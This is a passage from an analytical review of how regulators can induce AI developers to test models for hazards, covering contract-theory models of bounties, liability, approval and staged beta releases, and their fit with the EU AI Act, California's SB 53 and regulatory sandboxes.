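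This result depends on learning. When the hazard is uncertain, each clean test makes the next one less valuable, so the principal loses little by giving up the last tests. If everyone knew that the model contained a hazard, a clean test wouldn't have this effect. Halac and colleagues show that the principal would then let low-ability agents work as long as high-ability ones, unless it was better to exclude the low-ability agents altogether.

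A larger share of skilled developers can even lead to fewer discoveries. If 40% of developers were skilled instead of 50%, the regulator would let unskilled ones run all three tests, and developers would find hazards in 24.2% of models rather than 22.2%. So a regulator can't infer from fewer reported hazards that an industry is worse at testing. If more than 80% were skilled, the regulator would stop paying unskilled developers to test. Skilled developers would then have no contract to imitate and would earn no rent, a case that Halac and colleagues clarified in a 2017 note.

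The regulator can also reverse the order of the payments. It can pay an unskilled developer 11.8 at the start and take back 12.2 if two tests find nothing, instead of charging it 0.47 and paying 12.2 for a find. For any given test result, the developer ends up with the same amount under both schemes. Halac and colleagues compare such clawbacks to a publisher's advance, which an author may have to repay if they never deliver the book.

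Clawbacks have practical drawbacks for safety testing. A developer whose model is safe always has to repay the advance, even if it did every test. It would like to abandon the contract as soon as it has the advance, so the regulator needs a reliable way to recover the money. Under a bonus contract, the developer has already paid its fee and can only receive money from then on, so it has no reason to leave.

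Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2020), in *Learning from failures*, find that when production follows the experiments, a principal can reduce the agent's rent by asking for too much experimentation rather than too little. Safety testing similarly comes before release, so whether a regulator should ask for too few or too many tests may depend on whether it only pays for testing or also controls how widely the developer can release the model.

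### When the regulator can't check a report

In the models discussed so far, the developer can prove that it found a hazard. In Gerardi and Maestri (2012), *A principal–agent model of sequential testing*, the principal sees neither the agent's effort nor the results. Its only check is to compare the agent's report with the truth once that is known, and the best scheme pays the agent only if they match.

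Suppose the developer in the example can run one test and then reports "hazard" or "clean" without evidence. The regulator later learns whether the report was correct. A payment of 8.3 for a correct report of a hazard would cover the cost of the test. But the developer could skip the test and always report a hazard, which would be right 30% of the time and earn it 2.5 on average.

To prevent this, the regulator must also pay about 3.6 for a correct "clean" report. The developer then expects to earn 2.5 whether it tests honestly, always reports a hazard or always reports a clean model, so it has no reason to skip the test. This 2.5 is a rent that it would not earn if it could prove it had found a hazard. An earlier version of Gerardi and Maestri's paper likewise describes the agent as indifferent in every period between running the test and sending an uninformative message.

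Later evidence may never show whether an AI model was dangerous. If a developer reports a hazard and cancels the release, the regulator may never learn whether the model would have caused harm, and a released model can go years without an accident and still be dangerous. Halac and colleagues avoid relying on later evidence by assuming that a success is visible and that the state of an abandoned project stays unknown. Their contracts therefore suit flaws that a developer can demonstrate on request, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard.

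### What a bounty does to the model

In these models, the project is good or bad by chance. But a developer partly controls whether its AI model contains hazards, and a bonus for finding hazards makes them more profitable.

With the flat bonus of 18.7 and no fee, a developer expects to earn 1.71 from testing a model with a 30% chance of a hazard. If it reduced that chance to 10% by training the model more carefully, a test would bring in only 0.75 on average and cost 1, so the developer wouldn't test. It would lose the expected profit of 1.71 and also pay for the more careful training. A dishonest developer could instead plant a flaw, find it in the first test and collect 17.7 after costs. Charging a fixed fee in advance wouldn't change these incentives, because the developer pays the fee whatever its model is like.

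Liability can reward the same search without rewarding the flaw. Suppose the developer must pay 25 if it releases a model with an undiscovered hazard. Finding the hazard then saves it 25, which is as good a reason to test as a bonus of 25, so it runs three tests. The two policies differ in what they do to a developer deciding how carefully to train:

| Policy | Expected result with a 30% risk | Expected result with a 10% risk | Effect of careful training |
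|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 25 for a find | gain of 3.19 | 0 | loses 3.19 |
| Liability of 25 for a missed hazard | loss of 4.31 | loss of 2.50 | gains 1.81 |

Limited liability weakens this incentive too. If the developer could pay at most 10, it would test only while the probability of a hazard was at least 25%, so it would stop after one test. The regulator could add a bonus of 8.7 to restore the reward for finding a hazard to 18.7 and get all three tests done, but planting a flaw would then be profitable again. It could also pay the bounty to outside testers, who have no control over how the developer trains the model. They would need enough access to test the model properly, and the regulator would have to make sure they weren't sharing the money with the developer.

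### Approval, withdrawal and liability instead of payment

A regulator may not need to pay for testing if it controls something the developer wants. In the example, it could refuse to license a model until the probability of a hazard was below 10%, which takes three clean tests. The developer would have a 76% chance of passing and would expect to spend 2.69 on tests, so it would pay for them itself if the licence was worth more than about 3.5 to it.

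*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares such approval rules with two alternatives. In the model, a firm can pay for research before it releases a product of unknown safety, and more information arrives for free while the product is on the market. Society gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. The firm earns the same either way, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

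Under liability, the firm decides when to release and withdraw the product, and pays a charge for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, the firm decides when to release, but the regulator orders the product off the market if the evidence becomes bad enough. Under approval regulation, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal. Under all three, the firm decides when to abandon its research.

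The best policy depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. Full liability is enough if the firm captures the whole benefit, because the firm then faces the same gains and losses as society. Otherwise, full liability makes it too cautious. Suppose a safe AI model is worth 10 a month to society, of which the developer earns 4, while a dangerous one costs society 20 a month. Under full liability, the developer would gain 4 a month if the model is safe and lose 20 if it is dangerous. Leaving aside the value of learning more, the developer would keep the model on the market only if it was at least 83% sure that the model was safe, although staying would benefit society on average at any probability above 67%.

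A charge of 12 a month would correct this. The developer would then earn 4 or lose 8, which is 40% of society's gain or loss, so it would withdraw at the right time. But it would still pay the full cost of its tests while receiving only 40% of their value to society. Henry and colleagues find that such a firm gives up on promising products too soon and releases others with too little testing.

Ordering withdrawals encourages more research than liability does, even when both remove the product at the same point. The firm keeps everything it earns before the order, so getting a product to market is worth more to it. It will also do at least some research first, because a product released at the withdrawal threshold would be withdrawn immediately. However, if research is cheap enough, the firm releases the product earlier than it would under liability.

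Approval regulation works better than liability alone when a good product has large benefits for others. Best of all is a combination that depends on the size of these benefits:

- If they are small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and add some liability. Without it, the firm would spend too much on research into doubtful products, because it wouldn't bear the losses if they turned out badly.
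- If they are large, the firm does too little research even without liability. The regulator should then drop liability and make both standards more lenient than would otherwise be ideal.

Henry and colleagues relate this to a dispute in American law over whether a regulator's approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with the maker of an approved medical device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration didn't protect a drug company from claims under state law. Henry and colleagues conclude that protection makes sense only for products with large benefits to others, such as COVID-19 vaccines.

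It isn't clear which case applies to AI. A model that speeds up medical research could benefit many people who never pay the developer, while a model that mainly takes customers from a rival may create little benefit beyond the developer's own revenue. The same general-purpose model could do both.

The comparison also leaves out the hidden effort that made payment necessary. In Henry and colleagues' model, everyone sees the results of the firm's research. If a developer could skip its tests and report three clean results, it would still get the licence, and the regulator would wrongly put the risk at 8.5% instead of 30%. Approval can therefore replace a bonus only if the regulator can confirm that the tests took place, for example by having its own staff run them. Liability doesn't require this confirmation, because a developer that skips its tests still has to pay for any harm, up to the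 limit of its assets.

Lenient approval also relies on the regulator being able to take a product off the market. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harms appear only once they are under way and which are costly to undo. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to review its decision. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but an order to withdraw a model will come too late if the developer has published its weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

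## Mandatory beta testing when developers are more optimistic than society

Paying for tests is expensive mainly because the developer controls what everyone else learns. A regulator's task is easier if the evidence is public, for example because harm becomes visible among a system's first users. The regulator must then decide how many people should use the system while its risks are uncertain, and deal with developers that see less danger in the same evidence.

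### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

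This information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, so society should adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%. Society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

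Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The regulator could correct this by taxing each sector separately, with each tax equal to the expected damage that the sector's firms ignore. With the paper's numbers and the slower growth rate, a sector with damage of four times its output, half of it borne by the firm, would initially pay a tax of 71% of its output. A single tax for all sectors might not work, because it can't change the order in which they adopt. If the sectors that could do the most harm to others bear the least damage themselves, they will still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the regulator can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

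*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm comes to light only if people use AI. Suppose that full adoption would bring benefits of 1 a year, but that there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful and would also cause damage of 5 a year. If society couldn't learn, it wouldn't adopt AI, because the expected damage of 1.5 a year exceeds the benefit. But if it can reverse its decision, it can adopt AI fully for one year, lose 0.5 on average and learn whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that AI is safe and society gains 1 the next year, which is worth 0.7 on average. The trial therefore gains 0.2 on average, ignoring discounting.

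If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. With the same benefits and damage, a society that put the risk at 15% would adopt AI fully if it couldn't learn. If it could, it would start with 71% adoption, to limit the damage if AI turned out to be harmful. A society that put the risk at 22% would reject AI if it couldn't learn, but would start with 44% adoption if it could.

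The better assumption depends on the harm. Experts can check in a laboratory whether a model gives useful instructions for making a poison. But Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

### A small release before a large one

In the May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can beta test a system by learning from a small number of users before releasing it widely. In their model, developers tend to be more optimistic than society about the harm to other people, such as fraud or political polarisation, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

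The model has two periods. In the first, the developer releases its AI system to some or all of N households. In the second, after everyone has seen the results, it either releases the system to all N households or withdraws it. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the developer's choices with those of an imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses and shares society's beliefs.

Let *v* be the most that a user would pay for the system, after allowing for any harm they expect it to do to them. Each user also causes some harm to every household. Society expects this harm to be h_s per household and the developer expects it to be h_d, which is no larger. The developer's own exposure is χ, which is 1 if it suffers as much as a household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. Without regulation, each would release the system to everyone immediately if

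$$\text{planner: } (N+\chi)\,h_s \le v, \qquad \text{developer: } \chi\, h_d \le v$$

The developer releases a system that the planner would test first when society's expected harm is too high for the planner but the developer's own share of it is below *v*. The same two conditions, with updated beliefs, determine who would release the system in the second period.

A test on μ users produces useful information with probability

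$$\pi(\mu) = \left(\frac{\mu}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha} \text{ if } \mu < \kappa, \qquad \pi(\mu) = 1 \text{ if } \mu \ge \kappa$$

Here κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α is less than 1, so the first few users are the most informative. If κ is 100 and α is 0.5, a test on 25 users is informative half the time. After an uninformative test, anyone who initially thought the system too risky to release still thinks so and withdraws it.

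The best size for the test depends on a benefit-cost ratio, Λ. This is the expected gain per household in the second period from having useful information, divided by the expected loss on each test user in the first. (The formula also weights the two periods by their importance.) Measured in units of that loss, a test on μ users is worth π(μ)ΛN and costs μ. The difference is greatest when

$$\mu = \kappa \cdot \min\left\{\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\; 1\right\}$$

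With N = 1,000, κ = 100 and α = 0.5, a planner with a ratio of 0.1 tests the system on 25 users and a developer with a ratio of 0.2 tests it on 100, so doubling the ratio quadruples the number of test users.

This example uses invented numbers to calculate the planner's ratio. A user pays $10 in each period, and the two periods count equally. The system is either harmless or does $450 of harm to other people per user in each period. Society puts the probability of harm at 20%, so it expects each test user to cause $90 of harm, for a net loss of $80. If the test reveals whether the system is harmful, there is an 80% chance that it is harmless and that releasing it will gain $10 per user, so the expected gain is $8. The ratio of this gain to the expected loss per test user is 8/80, or 0.1.

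For all 1,000 households, useful information is therefore worth $8,000. A test on 25 users has a 50% chance of producing it and costs $2,000, so the average net gain is $2,000. The developer's larger test, on 100 users, is certain to produce it but costs $8,000, so for society it is no better than banning the system outright.

### Why taxes go wrong

A Pigouvian tax is a tax on the harm a firm does to others. The regulator can collect it ex post, after the harm has happened, or ex ante, based on the expected harm.

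An ex post tax works if the developer shares society's beliefs. In the example, the developer would pay $450 per user if the system proved harmful and nothing if it didn't. If it put the risk at 20%, it would expect to pay $90 per user and would choose the planner's test. But suppose it puts the risk at only 12% and would not suffer the harm itself. It then expects to pay $54 per user, a loss of $44 after the sale price. It also expects an informative test to clear the system 88% of the time, for an average gain of $8.80 per household. Its ratio is 8.8/44, or 0.2, so it tests the system on 100 users. A developer that put the risk below about 2% would expect to pay less than the $10 sale price and would release the system to everyone immediately.

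Optimism can also distort the second decision if the test leaves some doubt. If society puts the remaining risk at 4%, it expects harm of $18 per user and wants the system withdrawn. A developer that puts the risk at 2% expects to pay $9 per user and would still sell the system for $10.

Under an ex ante tax, the developer can't discount what it owes, because the regulator charges $90 per test user at the start. In the second period, the regulator again charges for the harm it expects, which is zero if the test has shown the system to be safe. The developer now loses $80 on each test user, just as society does. But it is still more confident than society that the test will go well, so its ratio is 8.8/80, or 0.11, and it tests the system on 30 users instead of 25.

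To get the developer to test on exactly 25 users, the regulator must add a surcharge for this extra confidence. The developer values useful information at $8,800 and society values it at $8,000, so the surcharge is $800 multiplied by the probability that the test is informative, or $400 for a test on 25 users. A developer that also suffered from the harm would need a further correction, because it would underestimate its own losses.

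The regulator can calculate the surcharge only if it knows that the developer puts the risk at 12%. If it asks, the developer will claim to put the risk at 20%, like society, and save the $400. Every optimistic developer has the same reason to pretend to be pessimistic, so the regulator learns nothing by asking.

The regulator could charge all developers the same tax per user instead of tailoring it. Suppose half of developers put the risk at 20% and the other half see no risk. To make both kinds test on 25 users, the regulator would have to charge the first $90 per user and the second $110. The best single rate is about $101, at which the first kind tests on 19 users and the second on 30. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a single rate generally falls short of the planner's result because it can suit developers only on average.

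In the example, this loses only about 1% of what the planner's test would gain. The loss would be larger if developers disagreed more about how the test would turn out. But private beliefs are a much greater problem for ex post taxes than for ex ante ones. The table compares the policies for a developer that puts the risk at 12%, using society's beliefs to calculate the gains.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
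|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000 | −$160,000 |
| Ex post tax on actual harm | 100 | $0 |
| Ex ante tax on expected harm | 30 | $1,980 |
| Cap of 25 users, then approval or withdrawal | 25 | $2,000 |

### When the developer can't pay

The ex ante tax looks almost as good as a cap if the developer can pay it, but a developer may not be able to pay $90 for each user who brings in $10. Guerreiro and colleagues study this limited liability by assuming that the tax in each period can't exceed the developer's revenue in that period. To separate this problem from optimism, they give the developer the same beliefs as society.

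An ex post tax then hardly deters the developer, because it expects to lose its $10 of revenue per user only 20% of the time. Its average bill is $2 per user instead of $90, so it skips the test and releases the system to all 1,000 households.

An ex ante tax still works in the second period. It takes all the revenue from any system whose expected harm exceeds its price, so the developer gains nothing by selling a system that society wants withdrawn. In the first period, however, the regulator can charge at most $10 per test user. The developer then breaks even on each user, so it has no reason to test on fewer than 100, the number certain to produce information. Society again gains nothing from the test.

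A cap on users works as well as before, since it doesn't require the developer to pay anything.

### Why a cap works without knowing beliefs

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether the system needs a test. If it does, the regulator limits first-period users to the number the planner would choose, which is 25 in the example. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

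Every developer in the model fills the 25 places, whatever it believes about the risk. In the example, each test user brings in $10 and makes an informative result more likely, so the developer wants as many users as possible. A developer that suffers some of the harm itself might want to limit the test, but never to fewer users than the planner wants, because it ignores the harm to others and is at least as optimistic as society about the harm to itself.

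The regulator then makes its second decision, to approve the system or order its withdrawal, based on its own reading of the results. If it approves the system, the developer will sell it, because any system safe enough for society is also safe enough for a more optimistic developer. If it orders a withdrawal, the developer must comply. The developer's beliefs therefore affect neither the test nor the release.

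The regulator wants the same test from every developer, so it doesn't need the menu it used to sort them when regulating safety effort. It doesn't need the power to commit either, because it does what looks best in each period. Developers have no reason to fear the ratchet effect, since the regulator's second decision depends on the test results and not on anything developers have revealed about themselves.

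The policy also works when users overlook the harm that a system does to them, such as weaker memory from relying on it too much. Users will then pay more than the system is worth to them, so the price no longer discourages the developer from releasing it. The regulator has to include this harm when it sets the cap and decides on approval.

### Prices and quantities

In 1974 Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should set a price, such as a tax, and when it should dictate a quantity. In his model, firms know their costs better than the regulator does. The regulator should dictate the quantity when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, according to the summary of his result in the March 2025 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper. For example, if avoiding each tonne of pollution costs a factory about $50, a tax of $49 will achieve nothing and a tax of $51 will stop all the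 pollution. A regulator that isn't sure of the cost would do better to set a limit in tonnes.

In Weitzman's problem, a quantity limit has a disadvantage because it stops firms from using what they know about their costs. A factory that could cut pollution very cheaply has no reason to do more than the limit requires. In the beta-testing model, the developer's private information is only an opinion about risk. The planner gives that opinion no weight, so a cap can achieve the planner's result exactly without using it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Jean-Jacques Laffont as a closer precedent, in which the firm and the planner have different expectations and prices must correct for the difference.

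The argument also doesn't establish that permits are better than taxes in general. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can do as well as the cap if it changes abruptly with the number of users. In the example, the regulator could charge nothing for a test on exactly 25 users and tax away all the developer's gains for any other number. It could instead offer a large enough subsidy to developers that choose 25. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's infinite tax, these schemes use money to impose a quantity limit, so the regulator still has to work out the right number of users.

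### Whose beliefs, and whose evidence

The cap is best only according to society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer is right that the risk is 12%, the best test has 100 users and gains $4,400, while a test on 25 gains $3,300, so the cap costs society $1,100. If society is right that the risk is 20%, letting the developer test on 100 users costs $2,000. Guerreiro and colleagues follow earlier economists in judging welfare by the planner's beliefs, but a regulator that is too pessimistic will set the cap too low. Only an informative test can correct the regulator's view.

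The developer's optimism may also rest on evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the disagreement is honest and that neither side starts with better information, so the test creates new public evidence and doesn't sort developers by what they know. A developer with conclusive private evidence that its system was harmless would still get only 25 users. Society would lose $9,750 in the first period by excluding the other 975 households, and $10,000 in the second if the test was uninformative. A licence that rewards good test results could make use of such a developer's knowledge, because the developer would accept terms that depend on passing. Guerreiro and colleagues say that ex post liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much.

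The test must be genuine and its results public. If the developer could hide complaints from the 25 users, the regulator would again face the problems of hidden effort and unreliable reports. Small tests may also miss some harms. For example, a test with 25 users won't show whether a system that writes political messages would polarise a country. The model can represent such harms by making κ as large as the whole population. In the example, the planner would then test the system on only two or three users, with about a 5% chance of learning anything, and would almost always withdraw it. This makes the policy close to a ban on systems whose harms appear only at scale.

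Even the small test depends on assuming that the first users are the most informative. In an appendix to the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which α is greater than 1 and each extra user adds more information than the last. The best choice is then either no test or one so large that it is certain to produce information.

The proposal also relies on the developer wanting to test. Although Guerreiro and colleagues call it mandatory beta testing, their rule only caps the number of users. The cap is enough in the model because the developer collects the whole benefit to users through the price and pays no fixed cost for the test. Suppose instead that the developer could charge only $2 for a system worth $10 to each user, and that the test had a fixed cost of $1,500. The developer would refuse to test because it would expect only $930 in revenue,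 although society would gain $500. The regulator would then have to enforce a minimum or pay for the test. Henry and colleagues found a similar problem when products have large benefits for others besides the firm.

Some developers restrict releases without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would do this to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a counterexample. They describe it as a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model, designed to produce information about its risks before a wider release.

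Project Glasswing fits the case in the model where a developer is worried enough about its own exposure to test voluntarily. But it doesn't show that developers choose the right number of users, and in the model they would choose too many. A developer holding back an AI model also gives little support to the assumption behind the case for regulation, which is that developers are too optimistic.

### Why the 2023 version favoured liability

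The first version of the paper reached a different conclusion. In the abstract of November 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues wrote that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the social optimum. They found that combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the optimum when testing is cheap, even if developers have limited liability.

In that version, the developer also chose how novel to make its AI system, and more novel systems had more uncertain effects. Approval can't fully control this choice. For example, suppose a developer can build a cautious system that is worth $10 to each user and does $1 of harm per user to others, or a bold one that is worth $12 and does $8 of harm. The regulator would approve either, since both do more good than harm. A developer that isn't liable will build the bold system and charge $12, although the cautious one is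 worth $5 more per user to society. If it had to pay for the harm, it would earn $9 per user from the cautious system and $4 from the bold one, so it would build the cautious one.

The 2023 version combined this liability with a mandatory test because a developer with limited liability might otherwise release a risky system untested. Even a tiny test revealed the harm completely in that version. A developer whose system caused more harm than it earned in revenue would then know it would lose all that revenue to liability, so it would withdraw the system without an order from the regulator.

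Two later changes reversed the advice. The September 2024 version added developers with different beliefs, which weakened the case for liability. If the developer in the example expected the bold system to do only $2 of harm, it would expect to earn $10 after liability and would build the system anyway. But that version kept the choice of novelty, so testing and approval still fell short of the optimum.

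The regulator could reach the optimum in the 2024 version by announcing that it would approve only systems with the right level of novelty, but the developer would have little reason to believe it. Once the bold system had been built, refusing to approve it would cost society $4 per user and achieve nothing, so the regulator would be tempted to approve it anyway.

By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had removed the choice of novelty from their model. The developer now starts with a finished system, and the only decisions left are the size of the test and the final release. The regulator controls both, so testing and approval can reach the optimum in the 2025 and 2026 versions.

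The change also removed one of the more surprising benefits of testing, which was that being able to withdraw a harmful system made it worthwhile to try a much more ambitious one. In a numerical example from 2024, a planner who had to release a system to everyone immediately would choose an innovation level of 0.16, while one who could test it first would choose 10.7.

Real developers choose what to build and also have private beliefs about its risks. Requiring approval after a public test can stop them from releasing a system the regulator considers too harmful, but it gives them little reason to build a safer one if both would pass. Liability gives them that reason, though a weaker one if they underestimate the harm or can't pay for it.

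## How the models compare with the laws in force in 2026

In most of these models, the regulator can pay or charge developers whatever the best scheme requires, and in many it can also commit to the scheme. The authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 have narrower powers. They can collect information and seek penalties, but neither law provides for paying a developer for showing that its model is dangerous.

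### What the European Commission can see and do

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission enforces the first set through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and access to the model for an evaluation. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a package of amendments passed in 2026 also lets the AI Office make on-site inspections.

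The Commission can learn more than the regulator in Singh and colleagues' model, where the regulator can only query a finished system. Inspectors may catch a developer that reports a test it never ran, but they would find it harder to judge how thoroughly its engineers looked for problems.

Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm across the EU, if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These powers resemble the withdrawal regulation that Henry and colleagues studied, because the developer decides when to release the model and the regulator acts afterwards.

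The Commission has only limited ways to bind itself. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. Under Article 93, the developer can use these talks to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. This assures the developer that the Commission is satisfied for now about one risk, but the Commission can still use what it has learned to set tougher terms for the developer's next model.

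Legislators can also change the terms for everyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it made the first formal amendments to the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. This is the opposite of the ratchet effect, since the terms became easier. But a developer that had paid to meet the original deadline gained less than it expected, and it may wait longer next time.

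### How much a fine of 3% can deter

Article 101 of the act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The 7% that Fryer cited is the cap on fines for practices that the act bans.

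In an invented example, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion can install a safeguard for €50 million. An accident would cost the public €5 billion, and the safeguard cuts its probability from 4% to 1%. That prevents €150 million of harm on average, so the safeguard is worth installing.

The largest possible fine is €300 million, or 6% of the harm from an accident. If omitting the safeguard breaks the rules, but the Commission would discover this only after an accident, the developer expects to pay at most 4% of €300 million, or €12 million. It saves €50 million by omitting the safeguard, so the fine doesn't deter it. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would install the safeguard.

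The Commission can fine the developer for breaking the rules even if no accident has happened. If the developer faced at least a one-in-six chance that the Commission would discover the missing safeguard and impose the maximum fine, its expected fine would be at least €50 million and it would comply. A low maximum fine is therefore a much smaller problem for a regulator that can observe precautions than for one that sees only accidents.

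The ceiling also depends on the whole company's turnover, whereas the tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model could take at most the revenue from the system itself. If the developer's new AI model brought in only €50 million a year, the maximum fine would be six times that. But for a company that earns all its revenue from one AI model, the maximum fine would be only 3% of a year's revenue.

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal relies on the same fines. If a model earned its developer €1 billion a year in profit, a €300 million fine alone would not persuade the developer to withdraw it. The Commission would need repeated fines, or periodic penalties that continue until the developer complies. Until these exceeded the profit, the order would work like a tax on staying in the market that is set too low.

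Article 101 also lets the Commission fine developers that refuse access to a model, withhold documents or supply misleading information. This discourages concealment, but the maximum fine is no higher than for breaking the underlying rules. If a document would prove an offence that carries the maximum fine, a developer may lose nothing more by withholding it, unless the Commission fines it separately for each failure.

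### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, lets companies that build the most capable models design their own ways of managing risk, but requires them to disclose what they do and the evidence behind it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act's aim as generating evidence for future policy while allowing public bodies to check companies' claims. The act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

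The state learns about developers from their published safety frameworks, their reports of serious incidents and their employees, whom the act protects if they report grave dangers. The act gives the state no power to approve a model before release, limit its number of users or withdraw it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies to false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a published framework.

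In the safeguard example, a penalty of $1 million would do little to make a developer keep a promise that cost it about $50 million. The developer could also avoid the penalty by promising less in its framework, which would harm it only if customers, investors or legislators reacted badly.

Legislators may use a developer's ambitious framework to learn which safeguards are practical, and may later require them. Ziosi and colleagues see such learning as a main purpose of the act and suggest that California's experience could also guide federal policy. A developer that expects such requirements has a reason to understate the safeguards it can adopt, which is the ratchet effect again.

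### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act also requires each EU member state to set up an AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. In a sandbox, developers can build and test systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The original deadline was 2 August 2026 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*), but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* The AI Office may now run an EU-level sandbox too, and *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives smaller companies priority in it.

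Under the Commission's draft rules, only systems not yet on the market can enter a sandbox. The authority and the developer agree on a plan that covers objectives, timing, methods and safeguards. A developer that follows the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't face administrative fines for violations during the test, and it can later use records from the sandbox to show that it complies with the act. It is still liable for harm to other people.

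Protection from fines is a promise about how the authority will use what it learns, so it gives developers less reason to hide bad results. It is also worth most to developers that expect to break the rules. Suppose the fine for a violation is €15 million and joining a sandbox costs €1 million in staff time. Protection is worth €300,000 to a developer with a 2% chance of being fined outside the sandbox and €6 million to one with a 40% chance, so only the second applies. A regulator looking for hazards may welcome this, because it can learn more from risky systems. But it would overestimate how dangerous AI systems generally are if it treated the participants as typical.

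Most evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016, and more than 50 countries followed. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements measured the UK sandbox's effects. Because it admitted firms in successive groups, the economists could compare firms before and after entry with others that had not entered. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital and were about 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

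These results suggest that a regulator can reward firms for accepting supervision without paying them itself, because investors provide the money. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox may have reduced investors' uncertainty about firms and regulation, but they don't rule out that investors took admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. In either case, the reward is for entering the sandbox and doing well there. A firm that discovers a serious fault during its test may lose funding if it reveals the fault, so it has a reason to hide it.

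Hilary Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that this kind of evidence shows that participating firms gained, but not whether regulators got better at their work or whether anyone else benefited from the firms' innovations. Cornelli and colleagues themselves caution that sandboxes often use public money and that funding young firms is only one of several goals, along with consumer welfare and financial stability.

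Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes, because participants are not representative and working closely with them can make a regulator too sympathetic to the industry. Regulators also face limits on sharing what they learn. Cooperation between countries has also been difficult. When an international network of financial regulators invited firms to run tests in several countries at once, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

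A regulator that learns from a sandbox could relax or tighten the limits on a technology as evidence arrives. Funding and patent data can't show whether regulators do this. A better test would be whether sandbox results changed guidance or rules, and whether those changes prevented harm outside the sandbox.

The AI Act makes learning an explicit goal of its sandboxes, and national authorities must report the sandboxes' results to the AI Office each year. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, conclude from experience in finance that authorities also need to set objectives in advance, keep negative results and report evidence in comparable forms. A more basic problem, they point out, is that experts haven't agreed on what scores an AI system needs to meet many of the act's requirements, such as robustness or lack of bias. Without such thresholds, a regulator can't define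 the non-compliant models that a licence based on test results should deter.

### When several developers compete

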